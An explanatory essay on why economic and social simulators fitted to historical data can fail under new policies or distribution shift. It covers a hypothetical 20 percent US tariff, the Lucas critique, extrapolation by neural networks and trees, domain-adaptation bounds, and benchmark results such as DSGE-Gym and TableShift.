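# Why economic and social simulators fitted to past data can fail in new conditions

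## What it means to fit a simulator to the past and use it on something new

In economics and the other social sciences, a simulator is a model that generates the path of an economy or society step by step, so that a user can change an input and see the effect. Central banks, finance ministries and trade agencies use simulators to compare policies before adopting one. Some simulators cover a single market. A whole-economy simulator covers households, firms, government and markets together, and its builders hope to use it for many different policy questions. The modeller sets most of the numbers inside a simulator by adjusting them until the output resembles what people and markets did over some past period. The simulator can fail when the process that produced those historical data differs from the process the user wants to know about. Statisticians call this difference a distribution shift.

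Suppose a government wants to know what an average US tariff of 20 percent would do to prices, imports and jobs. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *U.S. imports for consumption, duties collected, and ratio of duties to value* (2025) gives the duties collected as a share of all imports for every year since 1891. From 1974 to 2024 that share never rose above 4.0 percent, and in 2024 it was 2.3 percent. Even after the tariff increases of 2025 the year's average came to only 7.6 percent, according to USAFacts' *What is the average US tariff rate?* A modeller who fits a simulator to the half-century before 2025 therefore has no year that looks anything like the one in the question. (The Commission warns against treating the ratio as the height of the tariff wall, since goods that a tariff keeps out altogether pay no duty and drop out of the sum. Some products did face much higher rates.)

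The same table includes high-tariff years, with a share of 19.8 percent in 1933 and 29.3 percent in 1899. But the United States of 1933 was in a depression, and it traded different goods under different monetary and labour rules. It belonged to another regime, meaning a period or place in which policy rules and the ways people respond to them stay roughly constant. So the modeller has no data that combine the right tariff with the right regime.

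### What fitting does

Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, sets out fitting in a form that covers both economic models and machine learning. The analyst collects $n$ observed cases, each pairing circumstances $x_i$ with an outcome $y_i$, and picks a class $\mathcal{C}$ of candidate rules for predicting one from the other. Fitting means choosing the rule with the smallest average error,

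$$f^* \in \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{C}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the size of each miss. Economists usually pick a small class with a structure they can interpret, sometimes with a single unknown number in it. Machine-learning researchers pick a very large one.

Every term in that sum comes from a case that happened. If past tariffs were all between 1 and 4 percent, two rules that agree over that range get the same score, even if they disagree wildly at 20 percent. The range of situations in the fitting data is called the support. Outside it, the prediction depends on the analyst's choice of $\mathcal{C}$ and the details of the search. If $\mathcal{C}$ contains only straight lines, the prediction at 20 percent lies on the line fitted to tariffs between 1 and 4 percent.

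A holdout test, which checks a model against data kept out of its fitting, does not solve this problem. As Liang explains, the error on the held-out cases estimates the model's error on new data *from the same distribution*. If ten of the years since 1974 are held out at random, they will be years of low tariffs, like the years used for fitting.

### Exact relations that break

The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo gave the classic illustration in 1944. Someone tests a car on a flat, dry road and records the top speed at each throttle position. The resulting relation may be very accurate, and it is good enough for driving at a chosen speed. But it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it can fail as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little autonomy, a term he took from his colleague Ragnar Frisch, because it holds only while many other relations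 also hold. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have far more autonomy, because they still hold for their part of the car whatever happens to the rest. Haavelmo thought that finding highly autonomous relations took factual knowledge and intuition, and that no calculation on the data could replace them.

He also distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would move if the factor moved, from its factual influence, which is how much the factor actually moved the outcome in a particular set of data. The US tariff is a very good example. Its potential influence on prices may be large, but its factual influence from 1974 to 2024 was small because the tariff barely moved. An analyst who keeps only the variables that improve the fit could reasonably drop it.

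In a simple invented market, US buyers want $Q = a - p$ units of an imported good when they pay price $p$, where $a$ is the strength of demand that year. Foreign firms supply $Q = s$ units when they receive price $s$. With no tariff, buyers pay what sellers receive, so $a - p = p$ and the price is $a/2$. A statistician who records $a$ and the price every year will find that the price is always exactly half of $a$.

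Now the government adds a 50 percent tariff, and buyers pay $1.5s$. Setting $a - 1.5s = s$ gives $s = 0.4a$. Sellers receive $0.4a$, buyers pay $0.6a$, and the quantity falls from $0.5a$ to $0.4a$. Buyers and sellers still follow the same schedules, but the statistician's rule, which was perfect before the tariff, is now wrong about both prices.

The rule "price equals half of $a$" is a reduced-form relationship. It links observed variables, and it mixes people's behaviour with the policy in force, here a tariff of zero. The slopes of the two schedules (both 1 here) are structural parameters, which describe preferences, technology or constraints and which the modeller assumes will stay the same when policy changes. The discussions printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* contain the same distinction in general form: a parameter may keep its value from an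 old regime to a new one, while the expected value of $y$ for a given $x$ changes.

Real buyers might respond to a tariff by changing their plans and expectations, which would shift the schedules that the definition assumes stay fixed. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Estimating the slopes from a period without tariffs requires something that moves one schedule and leaves the other alone. A bad harvest abroad raises the import price without changing what buyers want at each price, so the purchases that follow trace out the demand schedule. *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) describes how the economist Jacob Marschak used this idea in 1953 to predict the effect of a commodity tax that nobody had tried. The tax matters to buyers only through the price they pay, so past price changes can stand in for the missing tax changes. An economist can then add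 the tax to the demand and supply equations and solve them again.

Marschak's method requires both the structural equations and a link between the new policy and some variation that people have already experienced. Marschak assumed straight-line schedules, which a few points determine everywhere. Without that assumption, past prices must have covered the range to which the tax will push them. Sometimes no link exists, as in Heckman's example of a policy that makes taxes random in an economy where they had always been predictable. If nobody has faced that kind of uncertainty before, past data cannot show how people will react to it.

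A 20 percent tariff is an intermediate case. Exchange rates and freight costs have changed import prices a good deal in the past, so the modeller has some relevant variation to use. But the modeller must also assume that buyers and firms respond to a tariff as they would to a rise in freight costs.

### Forecasts and policy counterfactuals

A forecast is a prediction of what will happen if things go on as they are, including policy. A policy counterfactual is what would happen under a policy that was not adopted or has not been adopted yet. In the toy market, the statistician's rule forecasts perfectly as long as the tariff stays the same, but it is useless for deciding whether to change the tariff. Conversely, someone who knows both slopes can work out what a tariff would do but may be unable to forecast the market because they don't know what $a$ will be next year.

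The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), made this argument against the large forecasting models of the day. He wrote the standard framework as

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t,\, x_t,\, \theta,\, \varepsilon_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ collects policy and other outside forces, $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock and $\theta$ is the set of fitted numbers. To evaluate a policy, the user feeds in a different path for $x$ and runs the equation forward. The comparison means something only if $F$ and $\theta$ stay put when the path of $x$ changes.

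Lucas noticed that working forecasters did not treat the parameters $\theta$ as fixed. They rarely used the available data from 1929 to 1946, although extreme values ought to be especially informative. They refitted their equations often, and when an equation had missed in the same direction for several periods, they shifted its intercept by the average miss. These practices are sensible for forecasting and resemble the best procedure when the parameters wander, $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_{t+1}$, with a fresh random step $\eta$ each period. The steps hardly matter over one quarter but accumulate over a long policy simulation. Lucas pointed out that small short-term forecast errors are therefore compatible with infinite variance in the simulated long run.

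Lucas concluded that policy simulations with fitted macroeconomic models "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about the consequences of alternative policies. That may be too strong. Two decades later, Heckman reviewed the evidence on whether policy shifts had changed the parameters of fitted models and called it mixed at best. Even so, a good forecasting record is not evidence about a policy the record does not include.

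An accurate forecast can be weak evidence that a simulator's mechanism is right. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that combines household behaviour learned from survey data with a transition model taken from economic theory. The simulator's one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8 percent of observed output, consumption and productive capital. Abrupt turning points, such as the pandemic year 2020, were harder to predict. Output seldom moves by more than a few percent in a year, so a forecast of its level can be very close even if much of the mechanism is wrong.

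More data from the same regime would not fix this. In *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, Vansteenberghe (2026) surveys attempts to estimate two central relations in monetary policy and concludes that no one can establish from a single regime that a parameter is independent of policy. Researchers can check whether the parameter stayed constant through past policy changes, but it remains a conjecture that it would do so under changes that have not occurred.

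### Three kinds of distribution shift

The mix of situations ($x$) can change while what people do in each situation ($y$) stays the same. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-light controller trained on the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic grows, queues form that were rare or absent in its training data. Drivers still behave as they did before, so adding data from heavy traffic would solve the problem, where such data exist.

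In concept shift, the same $x$ now leads to a different $y$. A person with a given age, education and occupation may earn much more in one US state than in another, and a model fitted in the first will be wrong in the second no matter how many people it was fitted to. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) studies 7,650 such transfers of a model from one place to another, using data on income, residential mobility and public health coverage. It attributes concept shift to missing variables and hidden confounders (unrecorded factors that affect both the situation and the outcome), and warns that data from the old place may reveal little about the new one. Social data nearly always have missing variables, so concept shift is the more worrying case for a simulator.

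The average level of an outcome can also jump and stay there, which economists call a location shift. Many office workers kept working from home for part of the week after 2020. A commuting model that assumes the old average would overpredict trips, even if it were still right about how rain or a fare rise changes travel. This is a change in the response, since the same rain now goes with fewer trips, but it deserves its own name because the model's errors are all in the same direction.

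Machine-learning texts usually give a different third category. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists label shift, in which the proportions of the outcomes change but the cases behind each outcome look the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a medical model trained on equal numbers of healthy and infected people and then applied to the general population.

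A 20 percent tariff could cause all three social kinds of change at once. Import prices would move outside their past range, firms might reorganise their supply chains and so respond differently to any given price, and trade could settle at a lower average volume.

### Three questions to ask about a policy

How much a simulator has to get right depends on the question. Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, sorts policy evaluation into three problems.

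1. What did a past policy do, in the place and time where a government tried it? For tariffs, this could be the effect of the US increases that began in 2018, which took the Commission's ratio from 1.4 percent in 2017 to 3.0 percent in 2021.
2. What would a policy that has been tried somewhere do in a different setting? Here the question might be what those same increases would do in Brazil, or in the United States ten years later.
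3. What would a policy do that nobody has ever tried? An average tariff of 20 percent on a modern economy that runs on global supply chains comes close to this.

Heckman calls the third problem the most ambitious and says policy analysts have to solve it daily. If a government proposes to repeat a policy and the analyst can adjust for changed circumstances, reduced-form relationships are enough, and Heckman's 1999 paper describes the job as a "table look-up exercise". If the policy is familiar but its level is new, the analyst has to interpolate or extrapolate, so the shape of the curve matters. The line between this case and the third problem is blurry. An average tariff of 5 percent is slightly outside the 1974 to 2024 range, while 20 percent is five times the highest value in that range.

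Even the third problem does not always require a complete model. According to Heckman, Marschak pointed out that different decisions require different parameters. To find out how an externally imposed price rise would affect consumers' welfare, an analyst needs the demand curve but not the supply curve.

### The main families of simulator

Most work on these questions uses one of five kinds of model, which differ in what the modeller fits and what they assume.

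A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several variables, such as output, inflation and interest rates, from their past values, and the modeller estimates all its coefficients from the data. It uses very little economic theory, but anyone who uses it to predict the effects of a different policy assumes that the coefficients would stay the same under that policy.

In a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, the economy's path follows from the choices of households and firms that look ahead and choose the best plan open to them. The modeller assumes the form of their preferences, technology and expectations, then fits the parameters to data or sets them directly.

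A computable general equilibrium (CGE) model calculates how prices and output in many industries adjust to a policy until supply matches demand in every market. The modeller usually fits it to the accounts of a single base year, assumes the form of the equations, and uses estimates from other studies of how strongly purchases respond to prices.

In an agent-based model, many households and firms follow decision rules, and their interactions produce the economy-wide totals. The modeller assumes the rules and who deals with whom, then adjusts the remaining parameters until the totals resemble the data.

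A learned world model is a neural network trained on observed paths to predict a system's next state from its current state and an action. Nearly everything in it is fitted, and anyone who uses it in new conditions makes the large assumption that the fitted pattern still holds there.

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) contrasts learned models with DSGE models. A learned model's account of how one state leads to the next comes from sampled paths, while a DSGE model's is deduced from theory, so it gives a consistent answer even for states nobody has observed. That answer can still be wrong if the theory is mistaken, and Xu lists this brittleness as the DSGE model's weakness. Up to the end of the last century, neither theory nor data-fitting had proved clearly better. Heckman judged that VARs stayed closer to the data but were hard to interpret in economic terms, and that economic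 data had yielded few stable structural parameters.

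## What a flexible model does outside the range of its data

Outside the range of its data, a fitted model's answer comes from its mathematical form, and common forms behave very differently there.

A decision tree divides the inputs into boxes and predicts the average past outcome in each box. The outermost boxes extend indefinitely, so the prediction stays flat beyond the data. Gradient-boosted trees add up the predictions of many small trees, so their predictions also go flat. A polynomial curves steeply up or down because its highest-power term eventually outgrows the others.

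Outside the range of its data, a standard neural network's predictions roughly follow a straight line. Its usual building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), is a function that is flat on one side of a point and slopes in a straight line on the other. The network fits a curve by adding many of these functions together, and past the last bend their sum is a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved for very wide two-layer networks that the prediction approaches a straight line in any direction away from the origin. In their experiments this happened almost immediately outside the training range, where a straight line explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the predictions.

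### A worked example with tariff revenue

Suppose that a tariff of $t$ shrinks imports to a fraction $e^{-2t}$ of their initial value. Revenue as a share of initial imports is then

$$R(t) = t\,e^{-2t}.$$

It rises to a peak of 0.18 at a tariff of 50 percent, then falls as the lost imports outweigh the higher rate. (The formula is invented, but real revenue curves must also turn down somewhere.)

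An analyst with revenue data for tariffs of 0 to 5 percent fits a line through zero and gets a slope of 0.93. Within that range, the line is off by a few percent. At a tariff of 60 percent, it predicts revenue of 0.56, but the true revenue is 0.18. The table adds three other models that follow the low-tariff data closely. The neural network's entry is based on the assumption that the network's last straight piece has the same slope as the true curve at 5 percent.

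| Tariff | True revenue | Line | Tree | Neural network | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 20% | 0.134 | 0.186 | 0.045 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| 60% | 0.181 | 0.558 | 0.045 | 0.493 | −0.075 |

The quadratic does best at 20 percent, but at 60 percent it predicts negative revenue. The analyst could not have foreseen either result from the low-tariff data.

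More data from the same range would not help much outside it. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks of fixed size to reproduce the curve $x^2$. Going from 5 sample points to 150 cut the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the networks placed their hinges better. But points inside the range give no information about where to put a hinge outside it. With a popular smooth alternative to the ReLU, the predictions still diverged from the true curve on both sides of the range.

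Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises beyond its data only if its structure matches the mechanism that produced the data. That seems right when the answer must be exact, but it is too strict a rule for policy work, where a rough answer is often good enough. For example, the quadratic above has the wrong formula but is still only 7 percent off at a tariff of 20 percent.

The analyst could have done much better by fitting a line to the logarithm of imports. In this example that logarithm falls by exactly $2t$, so a line fitted to the low-tariff data would also be right at 60 percent. Xu and colleagues found something similar in neural networks, which extrapolated well on some curved problems when the designer had built the right curve into the inputs or the architecture. But the designer has to know which curve to build in.

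Even when the true relationship is linear, a neural network can extrapolate reliably only if its training data vary in enough directions. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training, their networks extrapolated a linear relationship badly. The average US tariff was also nearly constant between 1974 and 2024.

### A ceiling on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the best-known limit on how large the error in new conditions can be. Their result covers yes-or-no predictions, and the error is the share of cases that a model gets wrong. In words, the error in new conditions is at most the error in the old ones, plus a distance between the two sets of inputs, plus a term that is small only if some single model does well in both. In symbols,

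$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda .$$

Here $h$ is the fitted model, $\mathcal{H}$ is the class of models it came from, and $S$ and $T$ stand for the old and new conditions (source and target). $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the distributions of the inputs. The distance depends on how much two models from the class can disagree:

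$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} \Big| \Pr_{x \sim D_S}[h(x) \neq h'(x)] - \Pr_{x \sim D_T}[h(x) \neq h'(x)] \Big| .$$

It is large if some pair of models agrees on nearly all the old inputs and disagrees on nearly all the new ones. The last term is the combined error of the best single model, $\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} [\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)]$. (With finite samples the bound has one more term, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

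The revenue example shows that the bound may guarantee very little. Suppose each model in the class predicts that revenue will exceed 10 percent of initial imports whenever the tariff is above some threshold. The true threshold is about 13 percent. The old tariffs run from 0 to 5 percent and the new ones from 20 to 60 percent. A model with a threshold of 10 percent and one with a threshold of 70 percent both make no errors on the old data, but their predictions differ in every new case. The distance therefore takes its maximum value of 2, and half of it is 1. Since the model with the true threshold is right everywhere, $\lambda$ is zero. The bound still allows an error of 1, so it doesn't rule out the fitted model being wrong in every new case.

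Only the first term can be measured before the new conditions arrive, using a holdout test. Measuring the distance requires a sample of the new inputs, but not their outcomes. A government knows the tariff rate it is planning, but not yet the import prices and exchange rates that will accompany it. Measuring $\lambda$ requires outcomes under the new policy, so its value has to be assumed in advance. Ben-David and colleagues expected the response to a given input to differ little between old and new conditions. That was reasonable for their examples, such as a spam filter that moves from one user's email to another's, because people mostly agree about what spam is, but it is a much stronger assumption to make about an economy.

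Some versions of the bound replace $\lambda$ with a direct measure of how much the response has changed. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this measure has no definite value when the new inputs fall outside the old support, because the old data do not determine the old response there. Their alternative mostly compares new cases with nearby old ones, which gives a definite value even without overlap. It also needs outcomes from the new conditions, so it can help diagnose a failure but cannot predict one.

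### A test in economies with known answers

Nobody can observe what would have happened in a real economy under a policy that was never adopted. Wenli Xu's DSGE-Gym, a benchmark from July 2026, avoids this problem by using artificial economies. Each is a DSGE model that generates both the history used for fitting and the correct answers for conditions outside that history. The benchmark covers eight economies, from small ones with 11 variables to the European Central Bank's New Area-Wide Model with 230.

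The standard training history covers 5,000 periods, with one policy rule and shocks of ordinary size. The learned model is then tested in three ways, each over 1,000 periods. The first test keeps the same policy rule and shock size, the second makes the shocks five times as large (five standard deviations), and the third changes the policy rule. The model receives the economy's current state and the next period's shocks, and it predicts the next period's state. Because the shocks are among its inputs, almost no randomness remains in the outcome, so its errors are mistakes about how the economy works.

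Xu compared a linear model and a small standard neural network with three sequence models, which take the last eight periods as input and are closer to modern learned world models. Two of the sequence models, the LSTM and the Transformer, are standard designs. The third, NextLat, is a Transformer also trained to predict its own next internal state. Errors are measured in standard deviations of each variable's movements in the training history.

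The main test uses a simple economy without money, in which the policy is government spending. The new rule raises average spending by a quarter and makes changes in it last longer. In familiar conditions the errors ran from 0.004 to 0.08. The next table gives the errors in unfamiliar conditions. Xu trained the models in the columns marked "wide" on a different history, also of 5,000 periods. The DSGE model generated that history with shocks of one to five standard deviations and four other policy settings.

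| Model | Large shocks, standard training | Large shocks, wide training | New rule, standard training | New rule, wide training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Small neural network | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 3.44 | 1.40 | 2.78 | 0.11 |
| Transformer | 3.82 | 1.50 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| NextLat | 3.31 | 2.00 | 2.39 | 0.28 |

Under large shocks the sequence models had errors of 3.3 to 3.8, 13 to 15 times the linear model's error. Nonlinearity in the economy does not explain this failure. Xu could solve the 230-variable model only in a linear approximation, so that artificial economy was exactly linear, and the sequence models still failed to extrapolate, with errors of about 3.4 to 3.5. The linear model's error in that economy was 0.33, which is much lower but hardly the "essentially exact" result that Xu describes.

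Simpler models were not always more accurate, either. In an economy with monetary policy and sticky prices, the small neural network beat the linear model under large shocks, with an error of 1.60 against 1.97. Xu tuned all the models only modestly and did not try every standard remedy, such as adding noise to the training inputs, so a team that put in more effort might get better results.

### Why some new policy rules did little harm

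The damage from a new rule varied enormously between economies. In one of them the government makes unemployment benefits more generous, which raises the normal level of unemployment. The models with standard training had errors of 3.3 to 5.7 under the new rule. In another, tighter climate policy cuts the carbon stock from about 0.99 to 0.60, and the errors were 4.6 to 6.9. In a third, cheaper entry for new firms raises their number from about 8.7 to 12.4, and the errors reached 12.9 to 18.9, with the linear model the worst of the five. (Part of that last figure probably comes from the unit of measurement. A slow variable such as the number of firms moves little in the training history, so a permanent rise amounts to many standard deviations.)

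The errors were only 0.16 to 0.28 in three other economies. In one, the central bank responds twice as strongly to inflation, which steadies the economy and keeps it within the range of states that the training history covers. Xu reports a similar narrowing of that range in the other two, one with a more aggressive fiscal rule and one with a monetary rule that counteracts exchange-rate movements. A new policy that keeps the economy near familiar states can therefore be fairly safe to simulate. But a modeller needs some idea of where the policy will take the economy before relying on this, and the fitted model is a poor source for that.

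Wide training removed most of the error caused by new rules. In the four economies where the new rule led to unfamiliar conditions, every model's error fell below 0.75. The linear model's error in the firm-entry economy fell from 18.9 to 0.03. For large shocks, the sequence models' errors fell by 40 to 60 percent in the main test, but the Transformer's error in the climate economy rose from 4.4 to 6.5. Wide training also made the sequence models less accurate in familiar conditions, because they had to learn a wider range of conditions from the same number of periods.

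This repair was tested under favourable conditions. The four added policy settings included the one used in the test, so, as Xu acknowledges, no model had to extrapolate to a rule absent from its training data. The added data were also correct by construction, because the true economy was itself a DSGE model. A central bank that generated training data from its own DSGE model would pass on that model's errors, and it could not check the data against history, because history has no such cases. Even a roughly correct theory may not be enough. When Xu used a linearised version of the true model to predict the effects of large shocks, its error was about 0.80, twice that of the small neural network.

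Xu has not yet compared the DSGE-generated data with equally broad data not based on economic theory, so the gain may come from breadth alone. The published results also cover only one period ahead, whereas a policy simulation uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, so errors can build up.

### Income, health and credit records

To learn how often real people's responses change, researchers need real data, not artificial economies. They fit a model to records from one place, group or period and test it on records from another.

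*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents a benchmark of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Good standard models lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy when they predicted income in a different region of the United States, and 6.3 points when they predicted deaths in intensive care for patients with a different type of insurance. They lost 22.6 points when they predicted whether borrowers in a different risk band would repay home-equity loans, and 34.5 points when they predicted whether pupils at a new school would answer their next question correctly. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a clear loss, so these figures do not indicate how common such losses are.

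None of the 19 methods tested, including several designed to withstand distribution shift, eliminated the gap in accuracy between the old and new populations. The methods that narrowed it did so mainly by becoming less accurate on the old population. Models that were more accurate on the old population still tended to be more accurate on the new one, with a correlation of 0.81 across tasks and methods.

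The gap was largest where the proportion of yes outcomes had changed most, but a shift in either the inputs or people's responses can cause that. Gardner and colleagues tentatively attributed much of the remaining gap to shifts in the inputs, because changes in the models' predictions tracked changes in the inputs almost perfectly. This is weak evidence, because a fixed model's predictions can change only if its inputs do, so the same pattern would appear whether or not people's responses had changed.

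WhyShift, another benchmark from 2023, suggests the opposite. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested models of income, residential mobility, public health insurance, taxi trips and traffic accidents in places and years other than those the models were fitted to. Changed responses were the main cause of the drop in performance in 80 percent of the 169 pairs of old and new settings they analysed. The expanded study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), covers 172 pairs from eight datasets and again finds that changed responses are the most common problem. Methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones.

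To separate the two causes, the researchers used a technique from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), which compares how well the model does in each setting on the kinds of people who appear in both. Any drop in performance on these kinds of people comes from differences in how they respond, and the rest of the drop comes from a different mix of people. The comparison requires some overlap between the settings, for the reason Chen and Xia give.

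The two benchmarks' results may differ partly because they separate old conditions from new ones in different ways. TableShift often splits people by poverty, education or disability status, which deliberately changes the mix of people. WhyShift relies heavily on moves between US states, where the mix may be similar while wages, prices and local rules differ. In one case, a model of income fitted in California did badly in Puerto Rico. Wang and colleagues improved it by adding a variable for language, which suggests that the apparent change in how income relates to the model's inputs was partly due to a missing input.

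Inputs were the main cause in only one WhyShift setting, a move from 2010 to 2017. One example is not enough to conclude that responses are stable over time. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) contrasts TableShift's moves between groups with the TabReD benchmark, in which every model is trained on earlier records and tested on later ones. TabReD uses industrial data, so it is only a rough guide to social behaviour.

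*TabDivER* (2026) tested recent tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on many different tables that can predict a new case from a selection of past ones. On the six TabReD datasets it used, the most similar past cases were often outdated because the relationship between inputs and outcomes had changed. Selecting more varied cases made little difference, raising the accuracy of the model TabPFN-v2 from 84.4 to 85.0 percent and lowering that of another, TabICL, from 86.0 to 85.6 percent.

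A few outcomes from the new setting can help more than a more sophisticated model. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, rewrote each person's record as text, used a language model to turn the text into numbers, and fitted a small neural network to the result. They hoped the language model's general knowledge would make up for missing variables. Among the transfers of a model from one state to another where one method clearly won, theirs won 85 percent for income but only 45 percent for public health insurance.

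They then continued the training with 32 people from the new state whose outcomes they knew. For public health insurance, this added 1.2 percentage points on average, and 5.4 points in the 500 moves with the worst response shifts. Thirty-two records from another state are easy to get, but a government still deciding whether to impose a tariff has no outcomes from it to train on.

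## When people change their behaviour because the policy changed

A tariff can make a fitted rule fail even if buyers and sellers go on behaving as before. But people also plan ahead, and a new policy can give them a reason to change their plans. The Lucas critique is the argument that relationships estimated under one policy can break for this reason. Lucas's reasoning goes in steps:

1. The equations of a large forecasting model describe decisions, such as how much households spend and how much firms invest.
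2. These decisions depend on what people expect to happen to incomes, prices and taxes.
3. What people expect depends on how the government behaves.
4. A modeller who fits the equations to past data therefore captures how people behaved while they expected the old policy.
5. If the government adopts a new policy and people notice, they revise their expectations and their decisions, and the coefficients change.

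Anyone who assumes that the coefficients will stay the same is assuming that people's view of the future won't change when the future does.

Sergi's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique* recounts that Ragnar Frisch raised this worry before Lucas, in 1938, about a model that Jan Tinbergen had built for the League of Nations. Lucas added that the coefficients change because people look ahead and choose the best plan they can under the policy they expect.

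### Inflation and unemployment

In *Lucas Critique*, Ljungqvist (2018) gives the Phillips curve as the classic example. The curve describes the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low when inflation was high. Many economists took it to mean that a government could choose permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

Suppose that unemployment, in percent, is

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e),$$

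where $\pi$ is inflation and $\pi^e$ is the inflation people expected. Only surprises matter. In Lucas's version, each seller sees the price of their own product before they see prices in general, so they partly mistake general inflation for strong demand and produce more.

For many years inflation has varied unpredictably around 2 percent. The best forecast is always 2, so people expect 2, and the data follow

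$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - 2) = 6 - 0.5\,\pi.$$

A statistician who knows nothing about expectations will find this line. It will fit the data perfectly and pass any holdout test on years from the same period.

Now the government decides to run inflation at 6 percent. The line gives unemployment of 3 percent, which is correct in the first year because people still expect 2 percent inflation. If they then close half the gap between expected and actual inflation each year, unemployment will be 4 percent in the second year and 4.5 percent in the third. Once they expect 6 percent inflation, unemployment is back at 5 percent and inflation is four points higher than before.

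The intercept of the fitted line was never a fact about the labour market alone. It equals $5 + 0.5\,\pi^e$, so the 6 contained the old 2 percent policy, and under the new policy it becomes 8. (The whole error is in the average level, the kind of jump that the econometrician David Hendry considers the main cause of forecast failure, whatever produces it.)

Modellers at the time knew that inflation works with delays, so they included past inflation and added up the coefficients to get a long-run effect. Lucas showed that this doesn't help. Suppose that half of any deviation from 2 percent carries over to the next year. The best forecast is then $1 + 0.5\,\pi_{t-1}$, and the data follow

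$$u_t = 5.5 - 0.5\,\pi_t + 0.25\,\pi_{t-1}.$$

With inflation at 6 percent in both years, this gives a "long-run" unemployment rate of 4 percent. The true long-run rate is still 5.

In Lucas's model, the slope of the trade-off also depends on policy, and the trade-off gets weaker the more unpredictably a government tries to use it. A seller attributes a share $\tau^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of any unusual rise in their own price to demand for their product, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of relative prices and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of surprises in the general price level. The share is a half when the two variances are equal, but it falls to a fifth if erratic policy then makes $\sigma^2$ four times as large, because sellers have learned that most price rises are due to inflation.

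Events in the 1970s seemed to support Lucas's critique. US inflation reached 12 percent in December 1974, and unemployment peaked at about 9 percent soon afterwards. Lucas noted that the fitted curves had roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation but missed the shift that followed. However, *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) shows that the modellers he attacked, including Lawrence Klein and Otto Eckstein, did not accept this account of the decade and mostly looked for other causes. The critique would lead one to expect high inflation alongside high unemployment, but other explanations fit that combination too.

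### Temporary and permanent policies

Lucas's other two examples show that people can respond very differently to the same change in income or taxes, depending on how long they expect it to last.

Lucas's first example concerns household spending. In the theory he used, people spend a fixed fraction of their permanent income, which is the steady income that would be worth as much as the income they expect. They can't tell lasting changes in their income from temporary ones, so they estimate their permanent income from a weighted average of past years' income. An economist who fits spending to past incomes will recover those weights.

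In an invented example, households spend 90 percent of their permanent income, discount the next year's income by 5 percent, and give each earlier year 0.6 times the weight of the year after it. The government gives a household an extra $1,000. If the household knows the payment will come every year, it immediately spends $900 more. If it knows the payment is a one-off, it spreads the money over future years and spends $45 more this year. The fitted equation predicts $387 in both cases, which is right only when households can't tell what type of income change they are seeing, as in the past data.

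The second example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Lucas examined an influential study by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, which had treated such a credit as permanent. But governments often use these credits to fight recessions, and firms then expect them to end. A firm that buys during a temporary credit pays less for a machine that will be worth the full price again once the credit ends.

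The table applies Lucas's formula to a $100 machine and a 10 percent credit, using his values for the cost of capital (14 percent a year) and depreciation (15 percent). The cost of holding the machine for a year is the purchase price plus the cost of capital, minus the machine's expected value at the end of the year.

| What firms expect | Yearly cost, credit off | Yearly cost, credit on | Fall in cost |
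|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never offered, then permanent | $29.0 | $26.1 | $2.9 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | $30.7 | $17.6 | $13.1 |
| On and off in alternate years | $37.5 | $17.6 | $19.9 |

Compared with the first row, the incentive to invest is about 4.5 times as large in the second and about 7 times as large in the third. Lucas warned that these ratios depend on firms adjusting fully within a year, and that realistic delays would probably shrink them. Even so, an error of this kind could easily outweigh everything else in the forecast.

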